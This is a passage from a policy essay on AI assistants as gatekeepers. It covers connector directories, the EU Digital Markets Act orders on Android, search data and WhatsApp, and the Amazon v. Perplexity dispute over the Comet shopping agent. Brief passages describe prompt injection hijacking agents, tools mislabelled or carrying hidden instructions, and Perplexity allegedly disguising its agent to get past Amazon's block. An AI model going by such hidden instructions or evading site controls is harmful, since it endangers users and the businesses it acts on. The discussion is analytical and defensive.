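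Users also have to find a listed service. OpenAI offers better placement and unprompted suggestions to plugins that prove useful and satisfy users, but does not explain in its guidelines how it measures either quality. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers ask for the ranking criteria, and one reports no traffic from an audience of 800 million. Unsuccessful developers are not neutral, and their apps may be unappealing, but without seeing the criteria they cannot tell whether the cause is a poor app or an unfair ranking.

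According to Anthropic's guide, no connectors are preferred and no company gets a faster review, though Anthropic does form strategic partnerships, which only it can initiate. Under its review criteria, a connector that passes an automatic scan is labelled "Community" by default. Some that Anthropic's system flags as highly useful go on to a fuller review and become "Verified". A connector's tools run the same way under either label, but websites embedded in it work only if it is Verified.

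Even a directory that favours no service still involves some ranking. If a patient asks for a dermatologist and four connectors could help, the model has to try one first. OpenAI forbids descriptions that urge the model to prefer one plugin over another, so developers cannot openly compete to be tried first. The choice depends on how OpenAI has trained and instructed its model.

Users can bypass Claude's directory by adding a server's address themselves, which is also how Anthropic tells developers to test their connectors. This is a safeguard for people who already know that a server exists, but it does little for a service that depends on strangers discovering it.

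### Hotels and travel agencies

Booking.com and Expedia were among the first companies with apps in ChatGPT. In *AI's new gatekeepers* (Hospitality Net, 2025), Brad Brewer argues that the two companies could become the default route to hotels in ChatGPT, and that hotels would then keep paying commission to reach their own guests. He wants the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act to standalone assistants. He also calls for assistants to admit any supplier that meets published technical criteria and to label paid placements.

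Brewer runs a company that sells AI distribution to hotels, so he benefits if hotels are worried. He warns that agencies could buy better placement but gives no evidence that either agency has done so.

The agencies would have an advantage even if OpenAI treated everyone equally. A single agency connector covers a great many hotels and shows their prices side by side. A traveller who might stay at a particular 40-room hotel once in her life has little reason to add its connector, and she would need 50 connectors to compare 50 such hotels. Hotels cannot avoid the agencies by favouring another assistant either. Claude's connectors include Booking.com and TripAdvisor, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps*.

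Small hotels would therefore need more than equal listing. They would also need assistants to search for suitable services when a traveller asks, without requiring her to install anything. The Agentic AI Foundation describes several projects working on this, including AI Catalog, a shared way for agents to discover services. If assistants adopted the same one, a hotel could publish its rooms and prices once for all of them. Each assistant's owner would still rank the results, much as a search engine does.

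### Reviewing connectors for safety

The companies have good reasons to vet connectors. MCP lets an assistant connect to servers whose operators have never dealt with the assistant's maker. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that developers traditionally registered an app with each service beforehand, which established some trust. Without that step, attackers can more easily trick people into granting access. A server can also mislabel its tools, such as by describing one that deletes files as read-only. The MCP specification therefore requires assistants to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

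Several directory rules address these dangers. Anthropic rejects tools with hidden instructions. It also requires developers to use separate tools for reading data and for changing it, so that Claude can ask before doing anything destructive. OpenAI verifies developers' identities and requires a demonstration account for any plugin that needs a login. A small clinic's software supplier could meet all of these requirements.

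Safety is a poor explanation for OpenAI's rules against duplicating ChatGPT's features, selling subscriptions or charging more in ChatGPT than elsewhere. OpenAI may have other good reasons for these rules, such as avoiding clutter or protecting users from pushy sales tactics, but it would need to justify them separately from safety. Anthropic's default listing suggests that a company can screen for safety without being very selective about whom it admits, although an automatic scan may miss problems that a human tester would catch.

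### One standard or several

Some rival protocols have already merged. IBM merged its protocol for communication between agents into A2A in August 2025. OpenAI and a community project had each designed ways to show forms and charts inside a chat, and in January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic drew on both to create a shared extension, MCP Apps. Nalley credits MCP's move to the foundation with making this collaboration possible, though he chairs the foundation's board.

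Earlier standards for agents are a less encouraging precedent. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the FIPA family of standards never reached the scale of the open web. The Semantic Web, a later project to label online data so that machines could interpret it, struggled because labelling took a lot of work and people found it hard to agree on shared vocabularies. MCP has better prospects because a language model can work from an ordinary description of a tool, without a vocabulary agreed in advance.

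Agreement is probably harder in shopping, where OpenAI and Google each have a checkout to promote. Protocols that do different jobs, such as UCP and AP2, can coexist indefinitely. But ACP and UCP overlap, so a shop that wants to sell through both companies' assistants may have to support both protocols.

With a single standard, a clinic could build one server that works with every assistant, and a patient who switched assistants would be more likely to find the clinic's service on her new one. New assistants could also compete more easily, since existing servers would work with them from the start. But a common standard would not limit what an assistant's owner could charge the clinic for reaching patients who use no other assistant. None of these protocols requires the owner to list services on equal terms, so that duty would have to come from a law or from the owner's own rules.

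## Phone systems, default settings and messaging services as gatekeepers

An assistant's owner can limit which services its users reach, but another company's software usually limits the owner too. ChatGPT on an Android phone can hear, see and do only what Google's operating system allows. A company needs Meta's consent to offer its assistant through WhatsApp.

### What an assistant needs from a phone

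Suppose the patient is driving when her clinic texts her a new appointment time. An assistant can help only if she can start it by voice and it can read the message, check her calendar and reply for her. The phone's operating system controls each of these steps.

A user can start an assistant by voice by saying a wake word such as "Hey Google". A small program on a low-power chip listens for that sound, even with the screen off, and starts the assistant. An app that cannot use the chip would have to keep the microphone and main processor running, which drains the battery. The assistant also needs screen context, meaning access to what the phone is displaying, to answer a question such as "Does that time work?" It can then act by calling functions that other apps offer, or by operating their screens as a person would.

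A phone's default assistant is the one that opens when the user holds down a button. Users can usually change it, but many keep the one that came with the phone, so companies have a reason to pay for their assistant to be the default.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a gap at any one of these stages would make fair competition with Google's Gemini unrealistic. That seems too strong, because ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a wake word on most phones. People can instead open the app and paste in a message. The argument is more convincing for errands. A driver can't paste in a message, and an assistant that can't act in other apps can only tell her what to do.

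### The order to open Android

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers to give other developers free and effective access to the features their operating systems control. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must provide this access for AI services on Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. The Android page of the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, many of which have until now been almost exclusive to Gemini.

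| Purpose | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Starting | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data on the phone | Search data that apps have chosen to share, without going app by app | Yes |
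| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Acting | Structured integration | Call functions that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Acting | Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate window while the user does something else | Yes |
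| Acting | System integration | Change settings, such as turning on "do not disturb" | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in models | Use the AI models already on the phone, with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own models on the phone | Run them with the same hardware resources as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Finish tasks while the screen is off | No |

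Google must provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and may not reserve it for the default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals the same function at the same time. Users can decide which assistants may use each feature.

With structured integration, a rival assistant could move the patient's appointment only if the clinic's app offered a function for rescheduling. Screen automation needs no such function, and the only condition the Commission mentions is the user's consent. Google must also open eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, to rival assistants.

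Google has until the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest, to make most of the changes. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, so that a user could call on one for driving directions and another for her calendar. The European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit in July 2027.

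Phone makers may still choose the default assistant and sell that position. A rival assistant could therefore do everything Gemini does on a phone and still depend on people to find and install it.

### Certifying rival assistants

Google objects that the order weakens Android's security. In its response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google states that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them. Google argues that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without that check.

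A prompt injection attack could do great harm through an assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app. The Commission therefore allows Google to limit the five most sensitive features to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google, which may not add commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

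This compromise gives Google some power over its competitors. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five features include those most valuable to a rival, that Google approves the certifiers, and that Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of harmful practices. Some of the criteria are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to check than whether an API works. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which outsiders benefit from Article 6(7).

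A published test that Gemini also had to pass would leave Google less room to favour itself. But attackers adapt to fixed tests, so someone would need to keep updating it and have some discretion in doing so. Outsiders will find it harder to monitor how Google uses its discretion, because the final decision makes fewer of Google's progress reports public than the April draft would have.

### Sharing search data

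The Commission's other decision of 16 July concerns the data Google collects from people's searches. When thousands of people search for "dermatologist open Saturday" and most click the third result, Google can infer that it should probably rank that result higher. A search engine with few users gathers this evidence slowly or not at all. Assistants have the same problem, because they rely on search to find current information.

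Article 6(11) of the DMA already required Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. According to the search-data page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, hardly anyone took up Google's original offer, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. Under the new decision, chatbots that offer search are eligible. They will receive queries, the results people saw, each result's position and what people clicked on, but not Google's algorithms.

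Google must anonymise the data in several steps.

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily tell which queries came from the same person.
2. It deletes unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as most people's full names, street addresses or account numbers.
3. It makes details such as location less precise, and deletes more queries where necessary, until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users the group will have at least 29,000 people.

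*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the location will be a NUTS 3 region, an EU statistical area that typically has 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants.

A company qualifies if it has offered search in the EU for two years, or is younger but has raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly search users there. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year. It may use the data only to improve search and not to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or copy Google's results systematically. Each company can receive data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days.

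The price covers Google's extra costs of sharing the data plus a reasonable return. Google may charge more in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer runs a search service large enough to be a gatekeeper itself, which could one day apply to OpenAI. Google had to finalise the dataset by November 2026 and must set prices by January 2027, when sharing begins.

Google appealed against both decisions on 29 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as saying that the company would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation". The Commission says that Google will share only separate queries, not search histories. The difference matters because a year of one person's searches would be much easier to trace to her than a single question about eczema.

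Google has a better argument about the remaining privacy risks. The Commission relies partly on contracts that forbid recipients to identify people, which would not bind someone who stole the data. The data can also name well-known people whom others have searched for. The Commission accepts that privacy law still applies to such records, and it can change the anonymisation rules if tests reveal weaknesses.

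The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order. News outlets had reported no ruling on that request by early December. An appeal alone does not suspend a Commission decision, so Google has to keep preparing to comply unless the court suspends the order.

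### Apple's terms

Apple gives outside assistants less access to the iPhone than Google gives Gemini on Android. On the iPhone, outside assistants run as ordinary apps, which cannot read or operate other apps' screens. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission, but ChatGPT only supplies answers to Siri, which still controls the phone. In Japan, where a smartphone competition law took full effect in December 2025, users can set the iPhone's side button to open another company's voice assistant.

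In June 2026 Apple introduced a much more capable assistant, Siri AI, and withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blames regulators for rejecting all its proposals for supporting other virtual assistants safely. The Commission rejected Apple's accusations, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

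Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and its Vision headsets. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA, but not those of the Mac or the headset, so the law seems to explain the delay, though it didn't necessarily make the delay unavoidable. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give rivals access to the features that its own services use, so Apple can avoid sharing a new feature in the EU by not using it there. European iPhone users then go without Siri AI, and rival assistants don't get access to the feature either.

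### Default positions and the US search case

American remedies have focused on defaults instead of features. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly, mainly through exclusive deals that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021.

When Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, Google was already paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones, so he applied the remedies to AI products as well as search. Google may not make exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and it may not require phone makers to promote Gemini to get Google's app store. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts for search and AI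 apps to one year.

The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement. He reasoned that a ban on payments would badly hurt companies that depend on them, such as browser makers, and that generative AI had already brought well-funded new competitors.

Annual contracts let those competitors bid more often, but Google can still afford to outbid most of them. Suppose the default position on a million phones wins an assistant 300,000 regular users. If Google earns $20 a year from each user and a newer company earns $12, Google can pay up to $6 million for the position and its rival only $3.6 million. The non-exclusivity rule helps more here, because the phone maker can take Google's money and still install the rival's app.

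Both sides appealed in early 2026. For now, a rival assistant in the US has some protection against exclusive deals but no right to the Android features that Gemini uses. In the EU, it will have access to those features from 2027, but phone makers can still sell the default assistant slot.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

WhatsApp users can message an AI assistant without installing another app. The assistant's maker connects it to the WhatsApp Business API, and it appears as a contact. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

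On 15 October 2025 Meta announced terms that excluded general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business API, leaving Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. A clinic, for example, could still use AI to answer its patients there. Meta argued that general chatbots strained a system intended for businesses to talk to their customers.

The Italian Competition Authority acted first, ordering Meta in *A576* (2025), announced on 24 December, to suspend the terms during an investigation because they might irreparably harm competition. The European Commission had opened its own case that month. Meta let rivals return for a fee in March 2026, but the Commission provisionally found the fee equivalent to the ban. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

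A small fee per message can shut out a free assistant. If the fee were 5 cents per reply, the assistant's maker would pay $15 a month for a user who received ten replies a day, while Meta would pay nothing for Meta AI's replies.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) notes that this was only its second such order under the current competition rules. The Commission can fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. Meta called the order overreach that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. That fairly describes what OpenAI gains, but small assistant providers gain the same access and could less easily pay for it. Meta appealed in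 August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

The appeal may depend on how much rivals need WhatsApp. According to commentary summarised by PYMNTS, the eventual case is likely to depend on whether access is indispensable to them, a test that would favour Meta because ChatGPT and Gemini have vast numbers of users elsewhere. However, the EU's highest court ruled in 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that refusing a company access to a platform designed for third parties can be unlawful even if the company could manage without it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies that ruling to Meta. The Commission appears to take the same approach, because it describes the API as infrastructure that Meta developed for third parties and had previously opened to them.

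### Does the Digital Markets Act cover chatbots?

All these European measures restrain companies that control a phone system, a search engine or a messaging service. They do not cover ChatGPT, which may itself become a gatekeeper between people and clinics or hotels.

One of the DMA's ten categories of service is the "virtual assistant", which Article 2(12) defines as software that processes tasks or questions and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Lawmakers had products like Siri and Alexa in mind. A chatbot that explains eczema from its training does not fit the definition, but one that reschedules an appointment through a clinic's connector seems to. ChatGPT can do both in one conversation, so the Commission would also have to decide which of its users count towards the DMA's thresholds.

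The Commission could instead treat ChatGPT as a search engine. It has already accepted that chatbots with search can receive data reserved for search engines, so it would be awkward to deny that they are search engines when deciding whether to impose duties on them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the DMA's threshold of 45 million. A firm normally also needs 10,000 business users in the EU and must meet the thresholds for three years, but the Commission can designate a smaller or newer firm after an investigation.

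### Designate chatbots, add a narrow duty or wait

The Open Markets Institute and others want the Commission to designate chatbots under the DMA. If ChatGPT were designated as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to offer continuous data portability and could not rank its own services above rivals'. But Article 6(12), which requires fair terms of access for businesses, covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Designation as a virtual assistant would therefore do little for a clinic that OpenAI excluded from its plugin directory, unless the directory also counted as an app store or ChatGPT as a search engine.

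A narrower option is a duty of "assistant neutrality". The owner of a widely used assistant would not be allowed to exclude or demote a lawful service because it competes with the owner's products or has not paid. The owner would have to label paid placements and give reasons for rejecting a service, but could still refuse unsafe ones.

Arcep's January 2026 report on generative AI proposes extending open-internet principles from networks to AI services. Internet providers can comply by carrying all traffic, but an assistant that recommends one dermatologist has to leave out others. A neutrality duty could therefore govern only the reasons for its choice, which are hard to see inside a language model. A regulator could test for bias by sending the same request a thousand times with a clinic listed as an advertiser and a thousand times with the same clinic not listed as one. If the clinic came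 first in 400 answers as an advertiser and 250 otherwise, the assistant's owner would have to explain the difference.

The International Center for Law & Economics prefers to wait before making rules, and early rules could burden new companies as they challenge Google and Meta. The WhatsApp case partly supports this view, because the Commission used ordinary competition law to restore access within eight months of the ban. However, the Commission could do this only because Meta already appeared dominant in messaging. Competition law would do little about the fees that an assistant without a dominant position charged clinics for access to its users.

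Waiting also looks riskier if it becomes harder to get users to switch assistants, as Netscape's decline showed in the browser market. In the meantime, requiring assistants' owners to label paid placements and explain rejections would cost them little and give regulators evidence on whether to designate any gatekeepers.

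## The right to send an agent to a website

When a patient tells an agent to move an appointment in her own account, she gives it delegated access. The clinic may not have agreed to this, and the rules that open phones and messaging services to rival assistants don't cover such access. Whether the clinic may refuse depends on whether the agent's maker needs its permission as well as the patient's. The leading US case on this question is about shopping.

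### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, the browser Perplexity released in 2025, runs on the user's computer and works much like Chrome. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant for a grey lamp from Amazon for under $100, it works in a loop.

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
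3. Those servers choose the next step, such as clicking on a particular lamp, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon therefore receives requests only from the user's computer. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, adds that the user's password never leaves her device. But Perplexity can see whatever is on the pages the Assistant works with, which may include her past orders.

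### Concealing the agent

A browser sends a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software, with each request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store.

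In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of passing its Comet browser off as Google Chrome, in breach of conditions that require agents to act transparently. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered Comet's user-agent string to get past the barrier.

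Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, and a shop can reasonably want to know whether it is dealing with a person or a program. But a legal duty to identify agents would let websites turn away any agent they chose, unless the law also limited their reasons for refusing. Signed requests would make the identification more reliable but would not remove this power. The courts have not yet decided in this case whether an agent must identify itself.

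### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

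In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She considered the decision a close one, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's losses easily passed the $5,000 threshold, because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

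The order never took full effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). A three-judge panel cancelled it on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

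*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, now relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August decision depends on that.

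### Why the court treated the customer as the visitor

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Writing for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, and the law treats it as a tool however advanced it is, so the visitor to Amazon's store had to be either the customer or Perplexity.

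He chose between them using the Supreme Court's definition of access, which is entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the customer's computer, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's. The customer had therefore gained entry, with the Assistant's help.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be responsible for the Assistant's actions because the Assistant acts on its own and Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the site. The comparison is imperfect because Safari does not choose what to buy, but under Smith's test, choosing the product matters less than accessing the site.

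Smith also found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Amazon's reading could also have made ordinary customers criminally liable as accomplices to Perplexity's entry, and he doubted that Congress had wanted that.

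The Californian law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. Smith reached the same result because that law also applies to the person who gains or causes access, and he again identified that person as the customer. This half of the opinion is less convincing. Perplexity's servers determine what is clicked, so Perplexity arguably causes the input.

The panel also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer lasting harm without an injunction. Amazon worried that the Assistant might pick a worse price or delivery option, but customers had chosen to use it and would not necessarily blame Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's.

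### Four earlier cases

Both companies relied on older cases about software that used somebody else's website. Two concern Facebook, and the other two concern the meaning of "authorisation", which the panel did not need to decide once it had found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers.

| Case | What happened | Result under the CFAA | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Power combined people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. | Power was liable. It needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. | Websites |
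| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. | He did not exceed his authorised access by searching for a forbidden purpose. | Users and agents |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | A browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users. | The trial court declined to treat this as access to Facebook's computers. | Agents that only read pages |
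| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. | The ban on access "without authorization" does not apply to public pages. | Anyone reading public pages |

Power Ventures was the precedent that most threatened Perplexity, because Power also had its users' consent. Smith distinguished the case without overruling it, on the ground that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and considered only whether that access was authorised. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the decision but notes that it falls short of the outright reversal some had hoped for. If a court finds that an agent's maker accessed a site, the maker may still need the site's permission.

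BrandTotal did not decide the question in Perplexity's favour either, because the extension in that case recorded what people saw as they used Facebook normally, while Perplexity's Assistant moves around Amazon's store and requests new pages.

In Van Buren the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a given part of it. The Ninth Circuit applied this in hiQ and reasoned that a public web page has no gate. EFF argues that most of Amazon's pages are public in this sense, and that a product page does not become private because the shopper is logged in. That seems right for product pages, but it would not help an agent in a clinic's portal, where a patient has to log in to see her appointments.

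### The limits of the decision

The decision interprets "access" in two statutes, as applied to the Assistant's use of Amazon on the evidence so far. Smith wrote that the panel was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (for a civil wrong such as trespass), and whether Perplexity might control some other version of the Assistant closely enough to be accessing Amazon itself. In footnote 5 he added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

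The decision was also preliminary. The panel found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, and a trial could produce different evidence. The panel considered only two statutes, and appeals courts elsewhere in the country are free to disagree. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. A site also does not need a statute to block traffic by technical means.

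### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Some agents run on the provider's computers rather than the customer's. OpenAI describes its ChatGPT agent as using its own virtual computer, and *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) observes that agents are increasingly moving to providers' servers. If the patient used one of these agents, her clinic could argue that the provider had accessed its website, because the provider's machines send the requests. If a court agreed, Power Ventures suggests that the patient's permission would not be enough once the clinic had objected.

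The provider could reply that the patient still gave the order. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, compares this to Cablevision, a copyright case about a service that recorded television programmes for its customers. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. But an agent makes far more choices than a video recorder, so the comparison may not persuade a judge.

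Under the August decision's reasoning, whether an errand is lawful could depend on where the agent's browser runs. The same instruction, with the same result, could be lawful on the patient's laptop and a federal crime on a rented server. That would be strange, especially since she might not know where her agent runs.

### Agents that store passwords

Perplexity said that Comet's users keep their login details on their own devices (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon believes that Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026, handles login details differently. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) first reported that Amazon, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency, blocked Muse on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product.

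Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials, according to Constantin. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into" people's passwords or payment methods, because these go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. Both accounts could be true, because a company's systems can store a password without passing it to the language model.

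Storing a password lets the provider's software log in when the customer is not there, although the storage itself is not entry into anyone's computer. If an agent checked the clinic's portal at three every morning for an earlier appointment, its visits would look more like the provider's own than visits made through a browser the patient was watching. A court could treat such an agent as the kind of control that Smith left undecided, but the patient could reply that she had asked for these checks.

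Stored passwords are also a practical danger, because anyone who stole one could do anything in the portal that the patient can. A clinic that complains about stored passwords but refuses to issue limited tokens has helped cause the problem.

### Blocks and bans

A site may try to keep agents out with software, as Amazon has done with several companies' agents. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks. After Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

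The August decision does not restrict such blocks or settle whether evading one is hacking. Wu argues that evasion is lawful if the customer's own login still works. He reasons that the site still grants her access and objects only to her choice of software, which makes the block a contract term written in code. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* similarly argues that the CFAA does not cover disputes about contractual obligations. A site could answer that blocking a specific program denies it access as clearly as a login page would. Wu acknowledges that the Supreme Court left open in Van Buren whether limits other than login requirements can make access unauthorized.

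A site can also forbid agents in its terms of use. Customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon were told in a pop-up that using an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon could close their accounts or perhaps sue them, but a shop has an obvious reason not to punish people who are trying to buy from it. Wu notes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon has closed any account over the Assistant, even though it has spent heavily on suing Perplexity.

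Suing the agent's maker over the terms is harder, since a contract normally binds only those who accept it. A site may be able to show that the maker accepted the terms itself or knowingly induced customers to break them. Goldman cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. He asks whether Amazon might also win on grounds other than hacking.

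How much a ban matters depends on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. Someone who loses an Amazon account can use another shop, but a patient who loses her portal account may have to phone for every test result, and finding another dermatologist could take months. Sector-specific rules can limit a site's freedom to refuse access. A US appeals court relied on such rules to stop one company from using CAPTCHAs to keep another's software out of nursing-home records.

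### The case for letting sites refuse

The National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and two publishers' groups filed briefs in the appeal, so the dispute matters to businesses other than Amazon. These groups' members would have to serve agents whose makers they have never dealt with.

Security is the most serious concern. An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection could place orders or read private messages, leaving the shop to handle the refunds and complaints. The panel's doubts about Amazon's evidence concerned one product on one site, so they do not show that the danger is small in general. A site that can recognise an agent can watch for unusual behaviour or ask the customer to confirm a large purchase. Security is therefore a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude them all.

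Agents can also be expensive to serve. If a customer's agent checked one air fare every ten minutes for 30 days, the airline would answer 4,320 requests and sell at most one ticket. A thousand such agents would send over four million requests. Limiting requests would avoid most of this cost without banning anyone.

Sites also lose advertising revenue when a program reads the page. Suppose a shop makes $2 on a lamp and another 40 cents from advertisements that the buyer sees while looking for it. If an agent ignores the advertisements, the shop has to raise the price or accept a sixth less profit. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's answer that Amazon wants to "bombard" users with advertisements and promote its own AI tools. Amazon complains that Muse bypasses its personalised recommendations, but customers who miss them can still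 shop without an agent.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that takes orders under its own name better than it fits Comet, which orders through the customer's existing Amazon account. With Comet, Amazon still knows who is buying and where to send the order.

### The case for letting users choose

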